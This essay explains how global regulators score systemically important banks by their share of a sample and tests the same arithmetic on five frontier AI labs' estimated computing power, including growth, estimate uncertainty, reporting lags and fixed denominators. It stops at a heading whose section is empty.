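# Scoring AI developers by their share of a sample while the frontier moves

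## How global banks are scored by their share of a sample

Global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, are banks whose failure would do wide damage and which must therefore hold extra capital. Regulators identify them each year using a score. For each of several activities, from lending across borders to holding securities for clients, they divide a bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The result measures the bank's share of the sample rather than its size in euros. The same arithmetic could in principle rank the companies that build advanced AI systems, but under conditions that are rare in banking: computing power that can grow tenfold in about two years, capabilities that spread to followers, and a set of competitors that changes from year to year.

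### Why regulators rank by damage

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, designs and runs the method for scoring global banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Both took up the task after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when governments rescued large banks because they feared the effects of letting them collapse. The FSB named the first group of G-SIBs in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

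The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rulebook chapter that contains the method, opens with the economic argument. A bank that maximises its own profit can rationally take risks that are bad for the system, because other people bear part of the cost if it collapses. Creditors who expect a government rescue also watch the bank less closely, so it takes more risk and becomes more likely to fail.

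The Committee measures a bank's systemic importance by the impact its failure would have on the world's financial system and economy, not by how likely it is to fail. In credit-risk terms, this is loss given default rather than probability of default. A cautious bank and a reckless one therefore get the same score if they report the same figures.

The extra capital reduces a bank's chance of failing, which the score does not measure. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, and it absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Suppose the failure of bank A would do five times as much damage as the failure of bank B. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, A's expected damage is five times B's, and A's chance of failing would have to fall to 0.2% to make the two equal. The score shows that A needs more capital, but not whether A is well run.

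### From thirteen indicators to one score

The Basel Committee scores banks on reported quantities, called indicators, grouped into five categories that count for 20% each. There have been thirteen indicators since a revision that the Committee agreed in 2018 and first applied to end-2021 data. In the December 2019 version of *Global systemically important banks*, the Committee explained that it chose indicators over models of how bank failures spread because such models were at a very early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters.

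| Category | Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (loans, securities, derivatives and commitments, with no allowance for how risky each is) | 20% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims outside the home country | 10% |
| | Liabilities outside the home country | 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% |
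| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody (securities held for clients) | 6.67% |
| | Payments activity | 6.67% |
| | Underwriting of new debt and shares | 3.33% |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated derivatives | 6.67% |
| | "Level 3" assets, which have no observable market price | 6.67% |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% |

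Each category reflects a way a bank's failure could do harm. Other banks cannot quickly take over the business of a very large one. A bank with operations in many countries is harder to wind down because many authorities must coordinate. Distress spreads between financial firms through their contracts with each other. If a bank that dominates a service such as payments fails, its customers struggle to find a replacement. A complicated bank takes more time and money to dismantle.

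The calculation starts with one division per indicator:

indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

The multiplication turns the share into basis points (bp), or hundredths of one percent. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 bp for size. The Committee divides by the sample total, called the denominator, which includes the bank's own amount. All money amounts are first converted to euros so that figures reported in yen and dollars can be added together.

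The Committee then averages the indicator scores within each category, except that underwriting and trading volume each carry half the weight of the other two substitutability indicators. It takes the simple average of the five category scores and rounds to the nearest whole basis point, rounding halves up. Before any cap, a bank that was alone in the sample would score 10,000 basis points.

In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 bp because it found that the category weighed more heavily than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. A bank that held 20% of all assets under custody in the sample and did nothing else would have a custody score of 2,000 bp and a substitutability score of a third of that. Its final score would be 133 bp without the cap and 100 bp with it. The cap would therefore keep the bank below 130 bp, the cut-off score from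 which a bank counts as a G-SIB.

The Committee sorts banks that score above the cut-off into buckets, each 100 basis points wide. The annex to the FSB's (2025) list gives the extra capital required for each bucket as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 bp | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 bp | 1.5% |
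| 3 | 330–429 bp | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 bp | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 bp | 3.5% |

A bank in bucket 2 with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets must therefore hold €15 billion of capital on top of the ordinary requirement. No bank is in bucket 5, which exists to discourage banks from growing into it. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add higher buckets, also 100 bp wide, with steeper capital requirements. G-SIBs must also hold a minimum amount of debt that can absorb losses if they fail, plan with regulators for their own orderly failure, and meet stricter expectations about risk management and data.

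The scores on any indicator add up to 10,000 bp across the sample, so in a sample of exactly 75 banks the average is 133 bp. The cut-off is 130 bp, so a bank becomes a G-SIB, roughly, by being as large as the average member of the sample. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025), a web page that accompanies the yearly results, lists the cut-off and bucket thresholds as fixed at end-2012. The denominators change every year. A bank that keeps the same share of every indicator therefore stays in its bucket, however much its balance sheet grows.

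Supervisors can override the calculated score, but the Committee wants them to do so rarely. They need documented evidence about the impact of a failure, and they may not argue that the bank is safe or that its home country is good at winding banks down. By design, a home supervisor must make a stronger case for lowering its own bank's requirement than for raising it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors.

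### A hypothetical bank scored step by step

The Basel Committee applied the whole method to an invented bank in the December 2019 version of the chapter. That version had twelve indicators, three of them in the substitutability category. The later revision added trading volume to that category. All amounts are in billions of euros.

| Category | Indicator | Bank | Sample total | Score (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
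| Size | Total exposures | 2,000 | 80,000 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 300 | 10,000 | 300 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 100 | 8,000 | 125 |
| | Securities outstanding | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Substitutability | Payments activity | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| | Assets under custody | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | Underwriting | 5 | 5,000 | 10 |
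| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives | 30,000 | 800,000 | 375 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 200 | 5,000 | 400 |
| | Level 3 assets | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims abroad | 150 | 20,000 | 75 |
| | Liabilities abroad | 100 | 20,000 | 50 |

Size has a single indicator, so the category score is 250 bp. Interconnectedness averages 300, 125 and 200, which gives 208.3. Complexity comes to 391.7 and cross-jurisdictional activity to 62.5. Substitutability averages 836.7, because this bank looks after a fifth of all the securities in custody, and the cap brings it down to 500. The final score is

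(250 + 208.3 + 500 + 391.7 + 62.5) ÷ 5 = 282.5,

which rounds up to 283 bp. That places the bank in bucket 2, with extra capital of 1.5%.

Without the cap, the bank would score 350 bp and land in bucket 3, so the cap lowers its capital requirement by half a percentage point. The result would be the same under the present weights, because custody and payments alone would put the substitutability score at 833 bp, far above the cap, regardless of the bank's trading volume.

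The bank's overall score doesn't show how much its share varies by category. It has 2.5% of the sample's exposures, 20% of the sample's custody business and well under 1% of its cross-border activity. Another bank with 283 bp in every category would get the same score and the same requirement.

### The sample and the yearly calendar

The scores depend on which banks' amounts go into the denominators. The Committee uses a large group of banks, called the assessment sample, to represent global banking. A bank is included if it is among the 75 largest in the world by total exposures, if it was a G-SIB the year before (unless supervisors see a compelling reason to drop it), or if its national supervisor judges that it should be added. The 2019 version of the chapter left open whether banks added by supervisors should count in the denominators or only receive a score.

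The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) require any bank with exposures above €200 billion to publish its thirteen indicators within four months of the end of its financial year. Participation in parts of the exercise is voluntary in some countries. If a bank sends no data, its supervisor has to estimate the values from public information.

The exercise follows the same schedule each year. Most banks report their position at the end of December, but Canadian banks close their books in October and Japanese and Indian banks in March. The Committee issued its instructions for the end-2025 data on 20 January 2026 and set 31 July as the last day for corrections. In the previous round, the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results on 2 October and then passed them to the FSB. The FSB publishes the list in November. The Basel Committee (2025) releases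 the denominators and each bank's indicators at the same time, as it did in 2025, so anyone can recompute a score and a bank can see how a change in its business would affect its own.

A bank's move to a higher bucket takes effect in the January fourteen months after the list appears, while a move down applies at once unless national authorities delay it. For most banks, the higher requirement therefore starts two full years after the date of the balance sheet it is based on. Few large banks change much in that time, but an AI developer whose computing power had grown tenfold would face a requirement based on a tenth of its current capacity.

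Reliance on year-end figures also encourages what supervisors call window dressing. Some banks briefly shrink the relevant activities around the reporting date, which makes them look less important than they are, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024) explained when the Basel Committee first proposed a remedy. On 16 October 2026 the Committee published final amendments against the practice, together with a consultation on the whole method (Basel Committee, 2026). The disclosure threshold may also rise from €200 billion to €350 billion, which could spare 24 banks the reporting, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

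### The list of November 2026

The FSB released its current list on 25 November 2026. It contains the same 29 banks as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4. Yicai's Chinese-language newsroom, 第一财经, names banks in the other three buckets in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). The five in bucket 3 are Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The seven in bucket 2 are Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank, Barclays, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs and UBS. The sixteen in bucket 1 include Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, Standard Chartered and Wells Fargo.

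Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, which takes its extra capital to 2%, and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1, which takes its extra capital to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). The year before, three banks had moved, with Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China going up and Deutsche Bank going down (FSB, 2025). In both years the FSB found that complexity contributed most to the changes in scores. The Basel result alone does not determine American banks' surcharges, because the United States also runs its own method with fixed coefficients, and six banks face higher surcharges under it (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

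Although the list is stable, the banks' shares are changing. Mok (2026) reported in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* that the combined scores of Chinese banks have overtaken those of American banks for the first time, while American scores fell in size and substitutability. A growing bank loses share if the rest of the sample grows faster, so these lower scores do not necessarily mean that American banks shrank.

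### The terms needed for AI developers

Applying the method to AI requires a set of firms to score and a quantity to add up. The firms are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A model here is a large neural network trained on data, and one developer may offer several. Because the frontier moves, a developer that stops improving its models is no longer a frontier developer within a year or two.

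Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. As a rule of thumb, the total for the common type of language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is counted per model and excludes the computing a developer spends on experiments or on running finished models for customers.

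A developer's total computing capacity is more convenient to measure in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI training. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100e, so one can add up chips of different makes and generations, much as the Basel Committee converts yen and dollars into euros before adding up banks' figures. The conversion is rougher than an exchange rate, because chips also differ in memory and in how well they work together. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100e would finish the training run described in the last paragraph in about 17 days.

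No authority or individual author appears to have published a proposal to score AI developers by their share of a sample, though somebody may have suggested it in a consultation response. Bank supervisors work from thirteen indicators with common definitions, reported every year. AI developers have no equivalent, so the scores here are the author's own hypothetical illustrations, worked out from published estimates of computing power. The bank thresholds will not transfer as they stand. In an example with invented round figures, a developer with 500,000 H100e in a sample totalling 5 million has a tenth of the computing power and scores 1,000 bp, almost twice the top of the bucket that JPMorgan Chase has to itself.

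## What happens to the scores when every developer grows at once

Suppose this developer doubles its computing power in a year, from 500,000 to 1 million H100e, while the sample total also doubles, from 5 million to 10 million. The developer still scores 1,000 bp, because a share-of-sample score changes only when a developer grows faster or slower than the sample as a whole.

### Why common growth cancels out

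In symbols, with x for a firm's amount on an indicator and T for the sample total, the score is

s = 10,000 × x ÷ T

Over a year the firm's amount grows by a factor g and the total by a factor G, where a factor of 2 means doubling. The new score is

s′ = 10,000 × (g × x) ÷ (G × T) = s × (g ÷ G)

A firm that triples while the sample quadruples keeps three quarters of its score. If all firms grow by the same factor, the sample grows by that factor too, so no score changes, whether the factor is 1.05 or 1,000.

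The sample's growth factor is the average of the firms' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. If two labs hold 60% and 40% of a sample, and the larger grows threefold while the smaller grows sixfold, the total grows by a factor of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. The larger lab's score falls from 6,000 to 4,286 bp, and the smaller lab's rises from 4,000 to 5,714 bp. The scores always add up to 10,000 bp, so one lab's gain equals the other's loss, and developers cannot all become more important by this measure in the same year, even if they all grow.

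A firm's growth also raises the total that its size is divided by. This hardly matters for a bank with a score of 250 bp, which would rise to 488 bp if the bank alone doubled in size. If a lab with a score of 2,845 bp alone doubled, its score would rise by only 56%, to 4,430 bp. The fewer and larger the firms in a sample, the more the score understates how fast a large firm is outgrowing the others.

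Uniform growth still cancels out when the thirteen indicators are averaged, because each indicator has its own denominator. If every bank's payments doubled and every bank's derivatives halved, no final score would change. The 500 bp cap and the rounding don't change this, since they apply to shares that have stayed the same.

For banks this is mostly a convenience, because inflation and a weak euro raise the amounts without making any one bank more important. Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics*, examined ten years of bank scores and found that exchange rates alone added an average of 5.6 percentage points to the denominators between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021. A fixed threshold in euros becomes easier to cross as the amounts rise. The number of participating banks above the €200 billion disclosure line grew from 86 in 2013 to 107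 in 2022, while the 130 bp cut-off needed no adjustment.

The G-SIBs' exposures rose over the same ten years, 2013 to 2022, but so did everyone else's, so the growth barely showed in their scores. Libertucci and colleagues calculate that size accounted for only 0.1 bp of the 12 bp fall in the average G-SIB score. Complexity accounted for 8.5 bp, and there the amounts did shrink, with the face value of the G-SIBs' derivatives declining by 10.5%. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether a bank's own amounts changed or only its share of the total, so one has to check the amounts.

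### Five AI labs from 2024 to 2025

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power the largest American AI developers use. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (since acquired by SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI). The estimates include computing power for research, for training and for running models for customers. They count what a lab uses, whether it owns or rents the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

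The table's hypothetical scores treat the five labs as a complete sample and computing power as the only indicator.

| Lab | End-2024 (H100e) | End-2025 (H100e) | Growth factor | Score, end-2024 (bp) | Score, end-2025 (bp) | Change (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 | 2,633 | 2,845 | +212 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 | 2,865 | 2,584 | −281 |
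| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 | 1,426 | 1,942 | +517 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 | 1,692 | 1,626 | −66 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0 | 1,385 | 1,004 | −381 |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

(Rounding accounts for the odd basis point.)

Every lab at least tripled its computing power in twelve months, but three of the five lost share. xAI is the clearest case. Its computing power grew by a factor of 3.03 while the sample's total grew by a factor of 4.18, so its score was multiplied by 0.72 (3.03 ÷ 4.18) and fell from 1,385 to 1,004 bp. To keep its score at 1,385 bp, it would have needed about 886,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is 271,000 more than it had. That shortfall is larger than its entire fleet a year earlier.

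Meta's score fell slightly even though the company quadrupled in size. Anthropic's score rose by 517 bp, more than five times the width of a bucket the Basel Committee uses for banks, while the average G-SIB score moved by 12 bp in nine years.

Epoch AI's pages give two figures for xAI, 615,000 and 635,000 H100e. The higher figure is from the methodology page, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The central estimates on that page are 554,000 H100e at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis and 61,000 elsewhere, which add up to 615,000. The 635,000 figure is a median that also reflects a one-in-three chance that part of another cluster was already running in December. Using it gives xAI a score of 1,033 bp and lowers the score of each of the other four labs by 5 to 9 bp, although their own figures are unchanged.

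Banks face the same side effect. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* warns that a correction to one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample. The effect is tiny in a large sample. If a bank with 2.5% of total exposures raised its reported figure by 10%, another bank's size score would fall from 300 to 299 bp.

### How uncertain the shares are

Epoch has to infer a lab's computing power from electricity use, spending and known data centres. It runs the uncertain quantities through a simulation many times and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). The last column below shows each lab's score if only that lab were at the bottom or top of its range and the other four were at their medians.

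| Lab | 90% range, end-2024 (H100e) | 90% range, end-2025 (H100e) | Resulting score, end-2025 (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 276,000–485,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2,220–3,326 |
| Google DeepMind | 214,000–775,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1,816–3,594 |
| Anthropic | 145,000–298,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1,457–2,580 |
| Meta | 124,000–480,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1,056–2,420 |
| xAI | 171,000–237,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 909–1,127 |

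Ranges this wide would make any fine-grained bucket meaningless. DeepMind's range is the worst, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at between a third and two thirds of Google's chips in operation, and admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork.

Uncertainty about one developer also makes the other developers' scores uncertain. OpenAI scores 3,139 bp if DeepMind is at the bottom of its range and 2,457 bp if DeepMind is at the top. Even if OpenAI measured its own chips perfectly, its score would still be uncertain by about 680 bp.

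If Epoch had overestimated every fleet by 20%, shares would not change, because the error would cancel just as common growth does. Errors specific to one lab do change shares, and most of Epoch's large uncertainties are of that kind.

xAI's loss of share in the first table looks fairly solid. Even if DeepMind was at the top of its 2024 range and the bottom of its 2025 range, which is about as favourable to xAI as an error in one lab's estimate can be, the other four labs together still grew 3.05-fold, against xAI's 3.03-fold. DeepMind's loss is much less certain, because it would become a gain if the lab had more than about 1.82 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is well inside its range.

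Anthropic's score probably rose, though the evidence is mixed. The 2025 estimate rests mainly on an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Reported spending on cloud computing suggests a much smaller fleet, since Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025. If its computing power had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have scored about 1,290 bp, and its rise of 517 bp would become a fall. Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations for the lower spending, that Anthropic's growth came late in the year and that its chips are cheaper. The low figure also seems unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses alone supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, on top of many chips from Nvidia and Google.

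A lab's score also depends on which chips count as its computing power. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Adding the full quarter would raise OpenAI's score from 2,845 to about 3,320 bp, a larger change than any that growth caused in 2025.

### Banks grow in decades what labs grow in months

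Total exposures in the bank sample, the official denominator, rose 55% from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €102.6 trillion at the end of 2022, according to the Basel Committee. By the end of 2024 they had reached €112.3 trillion, 69% above the 2013 figure. Libertucci and colleagues compared the Committee's sample with wider groups of banks and found similar growth.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor | Time to grow tenfold at that pace |
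|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' total exposures | End-2013 to end-2022 | 1.55 | 47 years |
| Banks' total exposures | End-2013 to end-2024 | 1.69 | 48 years |
| Banks' assets under custody | End-2013 to end-2024 | 2.28 | 31 years |
| Computing power of the five labs | End-2024 to end-2025 | 4.18 | 1.6 years |
| Computing power of OpenAI | End-2023 to end-2025 | 17 | 1.6 years |

The last column is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For the labs, that is 2.30 ÷ 1.43, or 1.6 years. The table includes assets under custody because they grew faster than any other bank indicator with figures back to 2013, and even they would take three decades to grow tenfold.

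At their 2025 pace, the five labs add 55% in less than four months. The bank denominators had their largest one-year increase since reporting began in 2021, when they rose by an average of 14.9%, mostly because of changes in method and exchange rates. The labs would grow that much in about five weeks.

One year is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but OpenAI's record suggests that 2025 was not unusual. OpenAI has disclosed that its electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100e. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. A regulator who scored labs by electricity would therefore see slower growth, and somewhat different shares, than one who scored them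 by H100e.

The available figures suggest that this growth is continuing in 2026. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing this year, roughly triple the 2025 amount, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter, close to its total for all of 2025. xAI had 554,000 H100e from the Colossus sites at the end of 2025 and about 1.1 million by the middle of 2026, even after SpaceX had begun renting part of the sites to Anthropic.

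These expansions change a developer's score only if it grows faster or slower than the total. If OpenAI exactly tripled in 2026 and the total grew 4.18-fold again, OpenAI would drop from 2,845 to about 2,040 bp. If the total also tripled, OpenAI would stay at 2,845. The five labs together doubled every six months in 2025, so at that pace xAI's doubling in half a year would barely move its score.

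### Two years between the data and the requirement

A bank's requirement takes effect two years after the date of the figures it is based on. Collecting and checking the data takes eleven months, and banks then get thirteen months' notice. The FSB based its 2025 list on end-2024 data and published it on 27 November 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. It set 1 January 2027 as the start of any higher requirement. Increases under the 2026 list will apply from January 2028.

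For a bank sample that grows by 5% a year, the amounts are about 10% out of date when the requirement starts. With the same delay, an AI requirement that took effect in January 2026 would have relied on data from the end of 2023, when OpenAI had 103,000 H100e. By January 2026 it had 17 times as many. Dropping the notice period would solve only part of the problem, because the data work would still take eleven months, and at the labs' 2025 pace the total would grow 3.7-fold in that time.

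Stale totals are a problem for scoring the five labs because the labs' shares are not stable. Common growth cancels out of old data just as it does out of new data, so a two-year-old share is a good guide where shares are stable, as they mostly are among banks. At the end of 2024 Anthropic and xAI scored 1,426 and 1,385 bp, which would put them in the same bucket if the bank buckets continued upwards in steps of 100 bp. A year later Anthropic's score was almost twice xAI's.

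The bank rules would make this gap worse, because they normally delay only increases. Under the 2026 calendar, xAI would move down four steps in November 2026, but Anthropic wouldn't move up six steps until January 2028. For thirteen months, xAI would have a lighter requirement despite having tripled, while Anthropic would keep its old one despite having grown almost sixfold. Regulators chose the delay for firms that change slowly, and removing it would be one of the first changes in any serious adaptation to AI.

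### Is systemic importance really relative?

A faster calendar would not touch the deeper issue, which is whether a score ought to ignore common growth in the first place. There is a respectable argument that it should, and the US Federal Reserve has likewise remarked that systemic risk is relative. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A firm is systemically important to the extent that its failure would harm others.
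2. That harm depends on the firm's weight among the firms that could take its place.
3. Growth common to all firms leaves each firm's weight unchanged.
4. So growth common to all firms leaves each firm's systemic importance unchanged.

The problems are in the first two steps. The third is the arithmetic from the start of this section, which is sound as long as the same firms stay in the sample.

"Failure" has a fairly clear meaning for a bank. The bank runs out of money or loses its creditors' trust, stops paying, and the damage spreads. An AI developer can fail in this way too. It may go bankrupt or lose its data centres, stranding customers who have built their work around its models. But an AI developer can also do great harm while its business thrives, for example if its model helps an attacker break into a water company's computers. An argument that defines importance by the damage from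 collapse doesn't cover such a case, so its first step needs to include harm from what a firm's products do.

A provider's share among its substitutes matters a great deal when its service stops. If OpenAI disappeared, the other four labs would need about 40% more capacity to take over all its work, because OpenAI has 28.45% of the sample's computing power and they have 71.55% (28.45 ÷ 71.55 ≈ 0.40). If xAI disappeared, the other four would need 11% more. By comparison, if a bank of average size in a sample of 75 disappeared, the other banks would need to expand by less than 1.4%. These percentages depend only on shares, so they would stay the same if every developer's computing power grew tenfold.

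The 40% figure probably overstates how much computing power rivals would need to replace. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and running models for its users in 2025, and rivals would only have to replace the half that serves users. That comes to about 20% of their existing capacity, some of which they could divert from their own research. Whatever the right figure, a score based on shares ranks the labs sensibly here, because losing OpenAI would be harder to absorb than losing xAI.

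Even so, the score covers only part of the harm from an outage. The harm also depends on how much the world relies on AI services. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on them, losing 28% of the supply will do far more harm than it would today, even if no lab's share has changed. Libertucci and colleagues raise a similar objection to the bank scores. They call the sample "a self-contained universe" because the scores don't account for how its members have grown compared with other banks, the wider financial system or the world economy. Supervisors can tolerate that omission for a long time when the denominators grow by 5% a year, but when the total quadruples in a year, the harm the score omits may soon exceed the harm it covers.

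The second step of the argument fails for harm that depends on what a model can do. If a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, the danger depends on the instructions, the person who wants them and the defences in place. The developer's share of the sample's computing power, whether 10% or 40%, does not directly affect any of these. Rivals with equally capable models would be economic substitutes, but they would increase the danger, because a user turned away by one lab could try another.

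### Ten times the computing power overnight

A thought experiment separates the two kinds of harm. All five labs receive ten times their existing chips overnight, along with the power and buildings to run them. The table shows some consequences, starting from the end-2025 medians. The training figures assume that a lab trains a single model on a fifth of its chips for 100 days, running them at 40% of their top speed.

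| Quantity | Evening | Next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the sample | 6.1 million H100e | 61 million H100e |
| OpenAI's score | 2,845 bp | 2,845 bp |
| xAI's score | 1,004 bp | 1,004 bp |
| Extra capacity rivals would need to replace OpenAI | 40% | 40% |
| Training compute within OpenAI's reach | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Training compute within xAI's reach | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

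If the computing power of all five labs grew tenfold overnight, no lab would cross a threshold and no requirement would change. That is defensible for the danger that one lab's service stops, at least until customers find uses for the new capacity. It is hard to accept for the danger from capable models. xAI, the smallest of the five, could train a model with over three times the computing power that OpenAI, the largest, could have used the day before. All five could run ten times as many copies of their existing models. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and OpenAI would have 17 million.

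If every developer has ten times the chips, an unchanged score is right only if the extra chips add nothing to the danger. Epoch AI describes the growth of computing power as a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI, and the labs are spending tens of billions of dollars a year because they believe the same. This doesn't show that the danger has grown tenfold, because ten times the chips may improve what models can do by much less than that, and a lab could waste them.

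A better reply is that defenders grow stronger too. Software companies can use the new models to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, and if both sides improve at the same rate, the balance between them may hold. This may well be correct for some harms, but the danger then depends on the strength of attackers relative to defenders, which a lab's share among labs doesn't measure. Some defences, such as building vaccine factories and replacing old hospital equipment, also take years however much computing power the labs acquire.

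A developer's share of the sample captures only part of its power over others. Much of the worry about a dominant AI company is that it will outrun its competitors. That depends on the ratio between fleets, so share is a reasonable measure of it. Anthropic's jump from 1,426 to 1,942 bp would deserve attention for that reason even if total computing power had not changed. But governments, courts and workers are outside the sample, and their resources have not grown tenfold. The scores therefore miss the power that all five labs gained relative to them.

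The same thing happened more slowly in 2025. By Epoch's medians, DeepMind had the most compute of the five developers at the end of 2024, with 420,000 H100e, and would have scored 2,865 bp. xAI had 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, almost 50% more, but would have scored 1,004 bp. To score the larger fleet higher, a regulator would have to divide both by the same fixed total.

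## Holding the denominator fixed or tying it to an index

Suppose a regulator divides every year's figures by the five labs' combined computing power at the end of 2024, which was 1,466,000 H100e. DeepMind's fleet at that date still scores 2,865 bp, but xAI's fleet a year later scores 4,195 bp instead of 1,004, so the larger fleet now gets the higher score. The drawbacks are that scores can exceed 10,000 bp and that somebody has to decide how long to keep using the 2024 figure.

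The regulator could also let the old total rise each year with an outside series, such as the size of the economy. One formula covers both designs:

s = 10,000 × x ÷ (T₀ × I)

Here x is the firm's current amount, T₀ is the sample total in a base year, and I is an index that starts at 1. The index stays at 1 if the denominator is fixed and follows the chosen series if the denominator is indexed. If the index grows exactly as fast as the sample total, the score is again the firm's share of the sample.

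American regulators have scored banks with a frozen denominator since 2015. In 2026 they proposed to index it.

### Why the Federal Reserve froze the totals

The Federal Reserve requires the largest US banks to calculate the Basel share score, which it calls method 1 and uses to decide whether a bank is a G-SIB. A G-SIB must also calculate a second score, method 2, and meet the higher of the two capital surcharges. Method 2 surcharges are on average about twice as high as method 1 surcharges.

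For method 2 the Federal Reserve replaced the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money that a bank borrows for short periods from large investors and other financial firms and that can vanish in a panic. In the other four categories it kept the indicators but swapped the yearly sample totals for constants. The formula for these constants, or coefficients, comes from the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015):

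coefficient = indicator weight ÷ average sample total for 2012 and 2013 × 10,000 × 2

The doubling makes method 2 scores comparable with method 1 scores. Total exposures have a weight of 20%, and the average total was €67,736 billion, or $90,428 billion at the average exchange rate of 2011–2013. The coefficient is therefore 0.0442 bp per billion dollars. A bank with $3 trillion of exposures gets 133 bp for size, and every further $100 billion adds 4.4 bp, regardless of other banks' exposures.

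Several commenters on the draft rule had asked for something like this. They complained that a bank could not reliably lower its share score by shrinking, because other banks might shrink too. They also pointed out that a strong dollar would make American banks look more important, since the Basel Committee adds up the sample in euros. The Federal Reserve agreed that a bank should be able to predict its score and lower it by its own actions. Fixed coefficients also let a bank calculate its score as soon as it knows its own figures, without waiting for the Basel Committee to publish the totals.

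It was clear from the start that economic growth would inflate dollar amounts and push scores up even if no bank became more dangerous. The Federal Reserve considered dividing the scores by economic growth but decided against it for two reasons. In a recession, such an index would push scores up and force banks to raise capital at the worst moment. The indicators also behave differently, so a simple mechanical correction was unlikely to suit them all. The Federal Reserve instead promised to review the coefficients periodically.

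### What eleven years of fixed coefficients did

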